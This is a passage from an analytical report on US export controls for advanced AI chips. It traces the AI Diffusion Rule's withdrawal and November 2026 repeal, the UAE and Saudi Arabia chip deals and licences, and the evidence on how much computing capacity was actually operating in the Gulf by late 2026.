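According to Chavez, G42 had already voluntarily removed Huawei equipment and sold Chinese holdings. The rule would have turned similar commitments into conditions that BIS could inspect. Operators would have had to report their chips and customers twice a year and open their records and sites to review. They would also have had to explain how they would verify that the chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers.

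The security requirements included yearly certification by outside assessors against the US government's strictest standard for civilian cloud services. The main server areas could have no windows, and operators needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Those procedures directly addressed Aschenbrenner's fear, but a promise to follow them means little from a company that the host government controls. BIS could withdraw an operator's status and refuse further licences, but the computers would still have been in the host country.

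Some of the terms required an operator to have a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so, and to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, or abusive collection of genetic data. These terms are closer to the conditions Amodei proposed in 2026 than a pure security agreement would be. A monarchy could have qualified without changing its political system, and the terms were vague enough that much would have depended on how BIS applied them.

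The limits on use mattered as much as the number of chips. An operator would have needed permission from BIS to use a Gulf data centre to train a model covered by the weights control. Without permission, it could have run models for customers and adapted an existing controlled model using up to 25% of the computation used in the original training. The most advanced training would have stayed in Tier 1 even if the Gulf had obtained a very large number of chips.

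The rule was less clear about the role of governments. One provision said the United States "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national operator, while another made an arrangement between the governments a condition of eligibility. On the stricter reading, the UAE and Saudi Arabia would have needed agreements with Washington before their companies could build at scale, and the companies could have lost their status if those agreements ended. The rule's design therefore included negotiations with the Gulf states, but these would have started from a published list of requirements.

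### Withdrawal without repeal

Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS as describing the rule as "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to "stymie American innovation". BIS promised a "much simpler rule" that would ensure American dominance in AI. The decision came amid protests from industry and partner governments.

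The complaint that the rule was complex is partly fair. An exporter had to work out the buyer's location, headquarters and ultimate parent, the chips' combined score, and how much of several separate limits remained. But complexity is a reason to simplify a rule, and BIS's announcement instead removed both the Tier 2 limits and the conditions for national operators, with no replacement for the time being.

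The announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO noted in its May 2026 decision that Commerce had published two versions of the announcement. On its web page, Commerce wrote that it "announced" a rescission, while in a PDF dated one day earlier it wrote that it "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process ended.

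The rescission process was slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) retitled the rule's entry in the government's regulatory agenda "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". According to Chemical Facility Security News, the spring 2025 agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. BIS sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

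Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether Commerce could set the rule aside without notifying Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to both houses, which then have 60 days to reject them through a special procedure. Commerce argued that it had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, but it considered the decision not to enforce the rule final and therefore a rule itself.

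GAO contrasted the case with the Education Department's decision to delay penalties for student borrowers who missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept building up, so their obligations had not changed, whereas Commerce had suspended the obligations of every exporter. GAO also cited Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which was hard to reconcile with the department's claim that it had changed only internal procedure.

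BIS did not resume enforcement after the decision. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, which was still legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, so a company that relied on the announcement in 2026 could in principle face a case from a less friendly administration in 2031. Pillsbury also warned of complications under General Prohibition Ten, which bars companies from dealing in goods they know someone has exported illegally.

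The legal risk was probably greater for sales to Poland than for sales to the Gulf. Exporters already needed a licence for the UAE and Saudi Arabia under the 2023 controls, so anyone selling to those countries would normally have had individual permission from BIS. A seller who sent 10,000 H100s to a Polish company without a licence would have had only a promise that the rule would not be enforced. The difficulty with the Gulf licences was that the limit of 790 million TPP was still in the regulations when Commerce authorised exports to G42 and Humain in November 2025, even though BIS no longer applied it.

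On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on which licence requirements still applied. In practice, exporters were back under the 2023 controls, so they needed licences to sell to the Gulf states and to companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed state, but not for most other sales.

Non-enforcement had mixed effects on the coalition's prospects. It freed democracies such as Poland and Switzerland from limits they had shared with the Gulf monarchies. But it also left the United States without a published standard for large projects in countries that still needed licences. A government that wanted several hundred thousand chips could no longer look up the requirements in the regulations and had to negotiate the terms.

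### The repeal of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and the country limits that governed licences under it. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the rule "has never been enforced".

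According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the repeal was part of a rule meant mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power in foreign data centres, a practice BIS had not treated as an export. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule.

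Morrison Foerster identified two parts of the 2025 rule that BIS kept. One is an exemption that lets private companies receive chips for development, manufacture or storage, with safeguards against delivery to arms-embargoed countries. The other is the worldwide reach of the "direct product" rule for advanced chips, so a chip made in Taiwan and sold in Warsaw is still subject to US regulations even if the sale needs no licence. BIS can therefore impose a new licence requirement on such chips without first extending its jurisdiction.

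BIS immediately used that power to restore the licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considered to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. In the five added countries, companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need a licence if the exporter files reports.

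The November rule relies more on penalties than the rule it replaced. In January 2025, BIS offered a higher limit to governments that promised to protect American chips. In November 2026, it warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The new rule has no national limits comparable to the 790 million TPP, so BIS can approve much larger quantities for a country than the old rule allowed under ordinary licences. BIS may still revise the rule, which is interim and open to public comment until January 2027.

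### Whether democracy decided access

The following table compares seven countries. It covers large orders of advanced data centre chips by companies with no parent in an arms-embargoed state. The middle column describes how BIS acted in practice, because the January 2025 rule was still the law throughout that period.

| Country | Under the January 2025 rule | In practice, May 2025 to November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
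|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Limit of 790 million TPP | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Switzerland | Limit of 790 million TPP | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| India | Limit of 790 million TPP | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Singapore | Limit of 790 million TPP | No licence needed | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Brazil | Limit of 790 million TPP | No licence needed | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
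| UAE | Limit of 790 million TPP | Licence needed; from July 2026, not for the government and named companies | Licence needed, except for the government and named companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Limit of 790 million TPP | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The first data column gives the limits for ordinary licences. Government assurances or approved operators could have raised these limits. BIS can still approve a sale marked "Licence needed". Under the 2023 policy, a Saudi company could expect approval, but it had to apply and could receive conditions that a Polish company would not.

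All 18 foreign members of Tier 1, the top level of the January 2025 rule, were democracies, so the tier looked much like the core of Amodei's coalition. But democracy was evidently not enough for admission. Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil had the same basic limit as Saudi Arabia, and their companies would have had to apply in the same way to become national operators. The published criteria were shared interests and protection against diversion, which many democracies may have met only in part. Without country assessments, readers cannot tell from the text why Belgium qualified and Poland did not.

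Dropping the rule gave Poland, Switzerland and India better access than the two Gulf states in most respects. The Biden administration had left these democracies out of the top group, and an assessment based only on the Gulf deals would miss their gain. The November rule made the pattern less consistent. A Brazilian company now needs a licence that an Indian company does not, and G42 can for now receive chips in Abu Dhabi more easily than a Brazilian company can in São Paulo.

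Ownership explains some of these differences. An American cloud company needs no licence for its data centre in Singapore, but a Singaporean competitor does. That fits a policy of keeping computing power under American control, whatever the politics of the host country. Ownership does not explain the rules for the Gulf, where the exclusion for American companies in the five added countries does not apply. Microsoft can receive chips in the UAE without a licence because BIS included it in a list of named companies in the July 2026 rule. There is no such list for Saudi Arabia.

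Regime type cannot explain the difference between the UAE and Saudi Arabia, since both are monarchies. On the face of the texts, the risk of diversion does not fully explain it either. BIS cited that risk in 2026 when it added Singapore and Brazil, and Kelley Drye had used the UAE to illustrate the same concern in 2023. Officials may have concluded that Emirati safeguards had improved, or they may have accepted the remaining risk for commercial and diplomatic reasons. BIS also loosened its policy towards China, the main country the controls were meant to exclude, by moving some chip sales to case-by-case review in January 2026. By the end of that year, a country's access depended on its place in the older country groups, on who owned the data centre and, for the UAE, on an arrangement written specifically for it.

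## The Gulf deals: announced terms and what was delivered

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, announced plans for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments published some of the terms, and journalists learned others from officials who asked for anonymity. Most details of the Saudi deals came from press releases by Humain and its American suppliers. Eighteen months later, the UAE's main buyers no longer needed licences, but there was little sign that much of the promised capacity was running in either country.

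### The terms announced for the UAE

The campus would have 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity on 10 square miles, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 would build the campus, starting with a 1 GW phase, and operate it with several American companies. The department presented the site as a regional base for American cloud services, since nearly half of the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE and a nearby data centre can serve them faster.

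The announcement also reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that run very large cloud services. This condition restricts who may use the computing power but not who may own the chips, so G42 could buy the chips itself and rent them to an approved American company.

The first phase became Stargate UAE. The UAE's ambassador in Washington listed its partners as G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and wrote that they planned to have 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of the total, in 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cost of the whole cluster at $30 billion.

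The best-known term of the deal, 500,000 chips a year, came from the press. Two unnamed sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000 chips a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that the American statements did not indicate which chips the campus would use.

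Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported the same quota and split in a story published by Fortune, *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), but described the deal as still under negotiation. Readers cannot check whether the two reports had different sources, and they support each other only if they did. A later Bloomberg story, published by The Star as *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), added that at one point before Trump's trip the American plan had been for about 100,000 chips a year. Some officials felt that the United States had not received enough in return for the increase, particularly on China.

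### What the UAE promised in return

The White House said the UAE would "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", in a statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* instead described the arrangement as a dollar-for-dollar match. If an Emirati fund paid for a tenth of a 1 GW data centre in Texas, it could claim to have matched 1 GW under the White House's wording, but under a dollar-for-dollar match it could count only its tenth of the cost.

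It is also hard to tell how much of the investment was new. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) announced more than $200 billion in commercial deals and the acceleration of a $1.4 trillion commitment the UAE had already made. American companies were raising large sums for data centres at home anyway. If Emirati money replaces another investor's, the United States gains no computing power from the matching investment.

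The published security terms are brief. The UAE promised "strong protections" against the diversion of American technology and said it would align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States. The two countries would also strengthen the checks on customers who use the campus. Reuters reported that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China. According to The Star, some American officials thought the accord's security conditions were not detailed enough. Neither government appears to have published the full text, so outsiders cannot compare it with the AI Diffusion Rule's long list of conditions for national operators.

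| Term | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 GW campus, 1 GW first phase | Published |
| Users | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Published |
| Investment | American data centres at least as large and powerful as the UAE's | Published |
| Security | Protection against diversion, customer checks, closer alignment of regulations | Published in outline |
| Chip quota | 500,000 a year, at least through 2027 | Reported by Malay Mail and Fortune |
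| G42's share | One-fifth of the quota | Reported by Malay Mail and Fortune |
| China | UAE to cut its AI ties | Reported by The Straits Times |
| Enforcement | Detailed security conditions, penalties, schedule for the matching investment | Undisclosed |

The undisclosed terms matter most for judging who controls the chips. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had promised that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE. The reported split would fulfill that promise by sending four-fifths of the chips to American companies, but only if both governments kept to a quota that neither had published.

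### Saudi Arabia's agreements with American companies

Humain announced its first large agreements on 13 May 2025, while Trump was in Riyadh. NVIDIA (2025) described plans for data centres with up to 500 MW of capacity and "several hundred thousand" of its most advanced processors over five years. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s, Nvidia Blackwell chips that are much faster than the H100.

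The chip designer AMD (2025) announced a separate plan with Humain on the same day. The two companies would invest up to $10 billion to install 500 MW of capacity over five years in a network stretching from Saudi Arabia to the United States. AMD did not say how much of this capacity would be in each country. It also promised "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, which takes only about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so AMD could have met this target with a few thousand comparable chips.

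Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Humain made a joint plan in May 2025 to invest more than $5 billion in infrastructure, services and training, and enlarged it that November. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) describes an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with up to 150,000 AI chips, a mix of GB300s and Amazon's own Trainium chips. AWS and Humain would provide, deploy and manage the chips together, which would give an American company a direct part in running the site. The announcement does not specify which of the two would own the chips.

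Humain's agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more ambitious because it covered training models as well as running them for users. In *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, a press release from November 2025, Humain announced that the two companies would jointly develop a network of data centres, with a main site of at least 500 MW, where xAI would train and run future versions of its Grok models. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, training a model covered by the weights control in a Saudi-owned data centre would have required BIS's permission. Training also comes closest to what Aschenbrenner warned against, since the host country would have a large cluster and possibly the weights of an unreleased model.

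The same press release named xAI as Humain's partner in launching the first 18,000 GB300s. Nvidia and Humain had already announced those chips in May, so adding up the two announcements would count them twice. Humain also raised its overall target that day to up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, but Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* noted that some of them would now go to the United States.

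In return, Saudi Arabia pledged broad investment in the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) put the total at $600 billion, with the first deals covering energy, defence, technology, infrastructure and minerals. The UAE's promise to match its own data centres was much narrower, so it was easier to check.

A smaller plan followed in October 2026. Humain and Nvidia would add up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 processors. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW of this was for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gave the newspaper's full breakdown:

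- **14 MW:** about 6,000 Blackwell processors, with installation to begin in the last quarter of 2026
- **50 MW:** processors of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation for the American customer, due in June 2027
- **20 MW:** Vera Rubin processors for Humain's own cloud service, due in July or August 2027

The 70 MW of Vera Rubin capacity, about 21,000 processors, still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counted towards its earlier targets. Even so, this plan is more informative than the target of 600,000, because it gives dates and quantities that outsiders can check within a year.

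### From announcements to licences

After these announcements, the 2023 controls still covered both countries, so each seller still needed a licence from BIS to ship chips. The expected approvals for the UAE did not come for several months.

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had licensed the first Nvidia sales under the UAE agreement. The sales were worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware, but all of the chips were for American companies with data centres in the UAE, and none went to G42. The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE* reported that the approval came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. The wait therefore seems to have given Washington some leverage over the investment, and possibly time to settle security terms that officials had found too vague in May.

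Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had used approvals from the Biden administration to build up computing power in the UAE equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100s, the generation before the H100. It also said the Commerce Department had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, for delivery as GB300s. These may be among the approvals that Bloomberg reported a month later. An A100 is rated at about 5,000 TPP (312 × 16), so the new licences covered roughly 300 million TPP, equivalent to about 19,000 H100s.

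G42 and Humain got their approvals on 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that both could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which most naturally means 35,000 each. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not list. It wrote that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them.

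The old rule provides a way to judge the size of these approvals. Nvidia's specifications for the GB300, without sparsity, come to about 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. The first figure gives 40,000 TPP and the second 60,000, and the regulation uses the higher score:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

That is more than two and a half times the AI Diffusion Rule's limit on ordinary licences for an entire Tier 2 country, but it falls between the rule's limits for a single national operator at the end of 2025 and of 2026. The quantity was therefore not far from what the Biden administration was prepared to accept from a company that met its published conditions. The main difference is that nobody outside the negotiations can tell which conditions G42 and Humain met.

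The approvals were small compared with the companies' plans. G42 received approval for 35,000 chips, about a third of its reported annual share. Humain also received approval for 35,000, less than 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips in the plan it had announced hours earlier. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) nonetheless treats the decision as a regulatory precedent. For the first time under the new policy, the United States had approved large quantities for state-controlled Gulf companies, whereas earlier licences for the UAE had relied on an American operator.

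Humain will probably need further licences. Its October 2026 plan includes 6,000 Blackwell processors and 21,000 of the more powerful Vera Rubin processors. If one Vera Rubin processor counts as 1.4 GB300s or more, that plan would use up the whole approval even without the 18,000 chips from the first announcement. BIS does not normally publish individual licences, so it may have approved more since November 2025.

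### The UAE rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the licence requirement for the UAE's most important buyers. The rule in the Federal Register moved the UAE into group A:5 and opened an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to some of these buyers. STA includes military items, certain satellites and spacecraft, and equipment useful in oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power.

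| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips | STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
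| Other companies | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless added | Not applicable |

The government's access does not extend to state-owned corporations or to its contractors. For any shipment without a licence, the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but purchasing agents and intermediaries need not be. Companies can apply to BIS to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. General restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to everyone, including the approved companies.

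BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that G42 and Core42 need to apply again only if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by the deadline. The binding text is stricter, because the approvals expire automatically on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". Read literally, this means G42 would lose its access even if it had become a U.S. company, unless BIS gave notice in time.

BIS also did not define what it means to become a US company, and the definition may affect the coalition's control over computing power more than the deadline does. G42 could set up a parent company in Delaware, move its headquarters, or sell a majority of its shares to Americans. Only the sale would clearly end the UAE leadership's control of the company. With a Delaware parent and the same owners, G42 would be subject to more American law, but a member of the ruling family could still direct it.

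BIS justified the favourable treatment mostly by pointing to the wider relationship with the UAE. It cited decades of joint work against Iran and its allied armed groups, the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, part of the American war with Iran that began in February 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in Washington's Iran strategy. BIS also mentioned trade, over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the technology agreement of May 2025.

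On diversion, BIS called the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling sensitive trade and noted that a BIS export control officer works there. It did not publish an assessment of whether G42 had complied with the conditions of the November 2025 licence. None of BIS's reasons concerns how the UAE governs itself or uses AI on its population. The rule rewards a government for military and economic support. That fits Amodei's 2024 offer to countries that back the coalition's strategy, but the rule does not meet the standards he proposed in 2026.

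The rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 can import before April 2027. Neither the 35,000-chip figure from November 2025 nor the old national limits apply, so any remaining quota would have to come from the unpublished agreement between the governments. The rule also weakens BIS's ability to impose security and reporting conditions, because BIS cannot attach them to a licence if a company doesn't need one. G42 may still have obligations under the agreement or its earlier licence. BIS can also let the approval lapse, which gives G42 a strong reason to behave well until April.

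BIS expected the rule to spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, though a single application can cover thousands of chips.

No similar rule covers Saudi Arabia, so Amazon and xAI can bring GB300s into Abu Dhabi without permission but need it for Riyadh. Saudi Arabia had also signed an AI partnership with the United States and promised large investments, which suggests that these alone were not enough to secure such a rule. The UAE's part in the war and its longer record of security work with BIS may explain the difference, but BIS has not given its reasons.

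### What was running in the UAE by late 2026

Stargate UAE was still under construction when its status was last confirmed. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images, company statements and estimates of chip supply. Its entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 23 November 2026, lists the site's current capacity as 0 MW and 0 chips. This is a cautious estimate, because the newest image behind the entry dates from 16 November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete and there was no clear evidence of others.

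Epoch AI expected the two buildings to begin operating in December 2026, with 200 MW and the equivalent of 253,000 H100s. It inferred the date from a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late. The partners also expected to open the first phase before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) in June and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) in late October. On 17 November, a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year". The partners may meet that target, but no public report had confirmed an opening by the start of December.

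Epoch AI's central estimate for completing the full 1 GW is January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. According to The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread the other 4 GW over several sites in the UAE because of the war, while the first phase continues with added protection against air attack. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

Construction may have limited the UAE more than export controls did. Humain's plan to run 6,000 Blackwell processors on 14 MW implies about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 35,000 chips licensed in November 2025 would need roughly 80 MW and would have filled less than half of Stargate UAE's first two buildings. The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would need more than 1 GW of new data centres every year, as much as the entire cluster that Epoch AI does not expect until 2028. The UAE could not have used that quota at the campus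 in 2025 or 2026, even if the US had granted every licence.

Epoch AI's entry also casts doubt on the reported split of ownership. Epoch AI considers G42 the likely owner of the chips in Stargate UAE and OpenAI the user. The finished cluster would hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, but Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million over the life of the deal. If Epoch AI is right about the owner, G42 would exceed its reported share with this project alone, unless Oracle buys some of the chips or the governments have changed the terms. American companies would then need very large sites of their own in the UAE to hold the "vast majority" that Sacks described.

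The clearest evidence of working chips in the UAE concerns Microsoft, which already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there in November 2025. That equals about 6,800 H100s, less than 3% of the computing power Epoch AI expects from Stargate UAE's first two buildings.

### What was running in Saudi Arabia

Humain's capacity is harder to establish. AMD's target of early 2026 had passed when *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported a further expansion in August, but no figure is available for how much AMD equipment was running. The same report described the AWS cloud project in Saudi Arabia as ready to launch in 2026. A cloud service can open with far fewer chips than the 150,000 in the AWS and Humain plan, so a launch would not show that the AI Zone was complete. No public source confirms that the first 18,000 GB300s are in operation.

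Reports on construction give a better idea of progress:

- **Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast:** Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026), published in September. In October they signed a preliminary agreement with the cloud company Nebius, which TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026) described as a framework.
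- **Al-Saad, in Riyadh:** Humain was still inviting bids in October for a 100 MW data centre with an estimated cost of $1 billion, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported.
- **A 6 GW campus:** Humain had chosen a contractor for infrastructure in September, on terms that bring the company in while the design is still under way, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

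A site out to tender in October 2026 will not run chips for some time, and a 100 MW building is a small part of a programme measured in gigawatts.

Humain's financing also falls short of its announced plans. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported loans from the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund in November. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million would pay for processors with a load of about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for power lines and substations that could eventually serve 1 GW. Humain also hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, that would buy about 66 MW,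 although Humain could borrow more against it.

Future deliveries also depend on American politics. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was close to Gulf leaders, announced his departure in November 2026. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock 2026), Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote *The Compute Coalition*, expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how customers use the chips. Members of Congress used the upheaval to press for new chip controls in the annual defence bill. Such controls could affect Saudi Arabia sooner than the UAE, because Humain still has to ask for each new approval.

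### How much the announcements prove

The announcements are fairly good evidence of alignment with the United States, and supporters of the deals can reasonably cite them even though the data centres are unfinished. In May 2025, both Gulf governments publicly committed their main AI projects to American chips and partners, and rebuilding those projects around Chinese suppliers would be costly.

The announcements are much weaker evidence of computing power. Most of the figures are qualified by "up to", cover three to five years, and may overlap with earlier figures. The companies had good commercial reasons to announce large numbers during a presidential visit and no legal obligation to reach them. Amazon's release warned that actual results "may differ materially" and that Humain had no obligation to update its statements. AMD's release listed export regulations among the risks to the plan.

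Humain announced 600,000 Nvidia chips, obtained permission for the equivalent of 35,000, and published dated plans for about 27,000. It scheduled about 6,000 of those, 1% of the number announced, to begin arriving in the last quarter of 2026. Someone who judged the deals by the announced number in November 2025 would have greatly overestimated both the help they gave the coalition and the danger they created, at least for the first year.

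A licence is better evidence than an announcement because BIS has to approve a particular buyer and quantity. However, it only permits a shipment and does not prove that one took place. Licences have also been less informative in the UAE since July 2026, because the largest buyers there no longer need them. Satellite images and power connections have become more useful evidence there, but the published images of Stargate UAE are a year old. The table below shows the position at the start of December 2026. Its rows overlap, so the figures cannot be added together without double counting.

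| Project | Announced | Licensed | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI campus | 5 GW | No overall figure; named buyers need no licence | No confirmed capacity |
| Stargate UAE, within the campus | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | G42: equivalent of 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; no limit from July 2026 to April 2027 | 0 MW according to Epoch AI, with 200 MW expected in December 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Further GB300s under its 2025 licences | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s in September 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s in November 2025; no later figure |
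| Humain and Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, partly in the United States | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | No confirmed figure |
| Humain and Nvidia, October 2026 plan | 84 MW, about 27,000 processors | No separate figure | First 14 MW due to begin installation in late 2026 |
| Humain and AMD | 500 MW over five years, partly in the United States | No public figure | No confirmed figure |
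| Humain and AWS | Up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh | No public figure | No confirmed figure |
| Humain and xAI | At least 500 MW | No public figure | No confirmed capacity |

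## Estimates of how much computing power moved to the Gulf

No government publishes a count of the AI chips in the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so researchers infer the number from power capacity, construction or chip sales. By their estimates, the two countries probably held less than 1% of the world's AI computing power at the start of December 2026. If G42 and Humain complete their announced projects by 2030, the share might reach a few per cent, depending mostly on how fast the rest of the world adds computing power.

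### What each estimate counts

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, produced a widely quoted figure in May 2025. The Abu Dhabi campus "would support up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200s", he wrote, as Combs, in *UAE chip deal*, reported. The B200 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the GB300s that the United States later licensed. Heim was converting electricity into chips:

5,000,000 kW ÷ 2,500,000 chips = 2 kW per chip

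The 2 kW per chip includes its share of the power for surrounding equipment. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes G42 builds all 5 GW and fills it with chips of one generation.

Two other reports together give the same ratio of 2 kW per chip. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) gave an expected total of about 100,000 Nvidia chips for the opening phase, and SiliconANGLE (2025) put that phase at 200 MW. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* used a rule of thumb of a million top-end chips per gigawatt, or 1 kW each. That is too low for this generation, since Nvidia rates the chip in a GB300 at up to 1.4 kW, excluding all other equipment.

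It is less clear whether the campus's 5 GW covers only servers and networking or the whole site, including cooling, a distinction Epoch AI makes in its *Methodology*. Except for the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI normally assumes that a site's peak demand is 1.4 times that of its computing equipment. If the 5 GW is for the whole site, about 3.6 GW remains for computing, enough for 1.8 million chips at 2 kW each.

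*AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) predicted more than 6 GW of operating data centre capacity in the Middle East by 2030. It also predicted that G42 would order hundreds of thousands of chips for 2026. The capacity figure comes from a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which forecasts each building's capacity by quarter. The forecast assumes that developers finish their buildings and find power for them. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data to subscribers, so the public cannot check the forecast site by site. Some of the chips G42 orders may go outside the Gulf, because it also runs computers in other countries.

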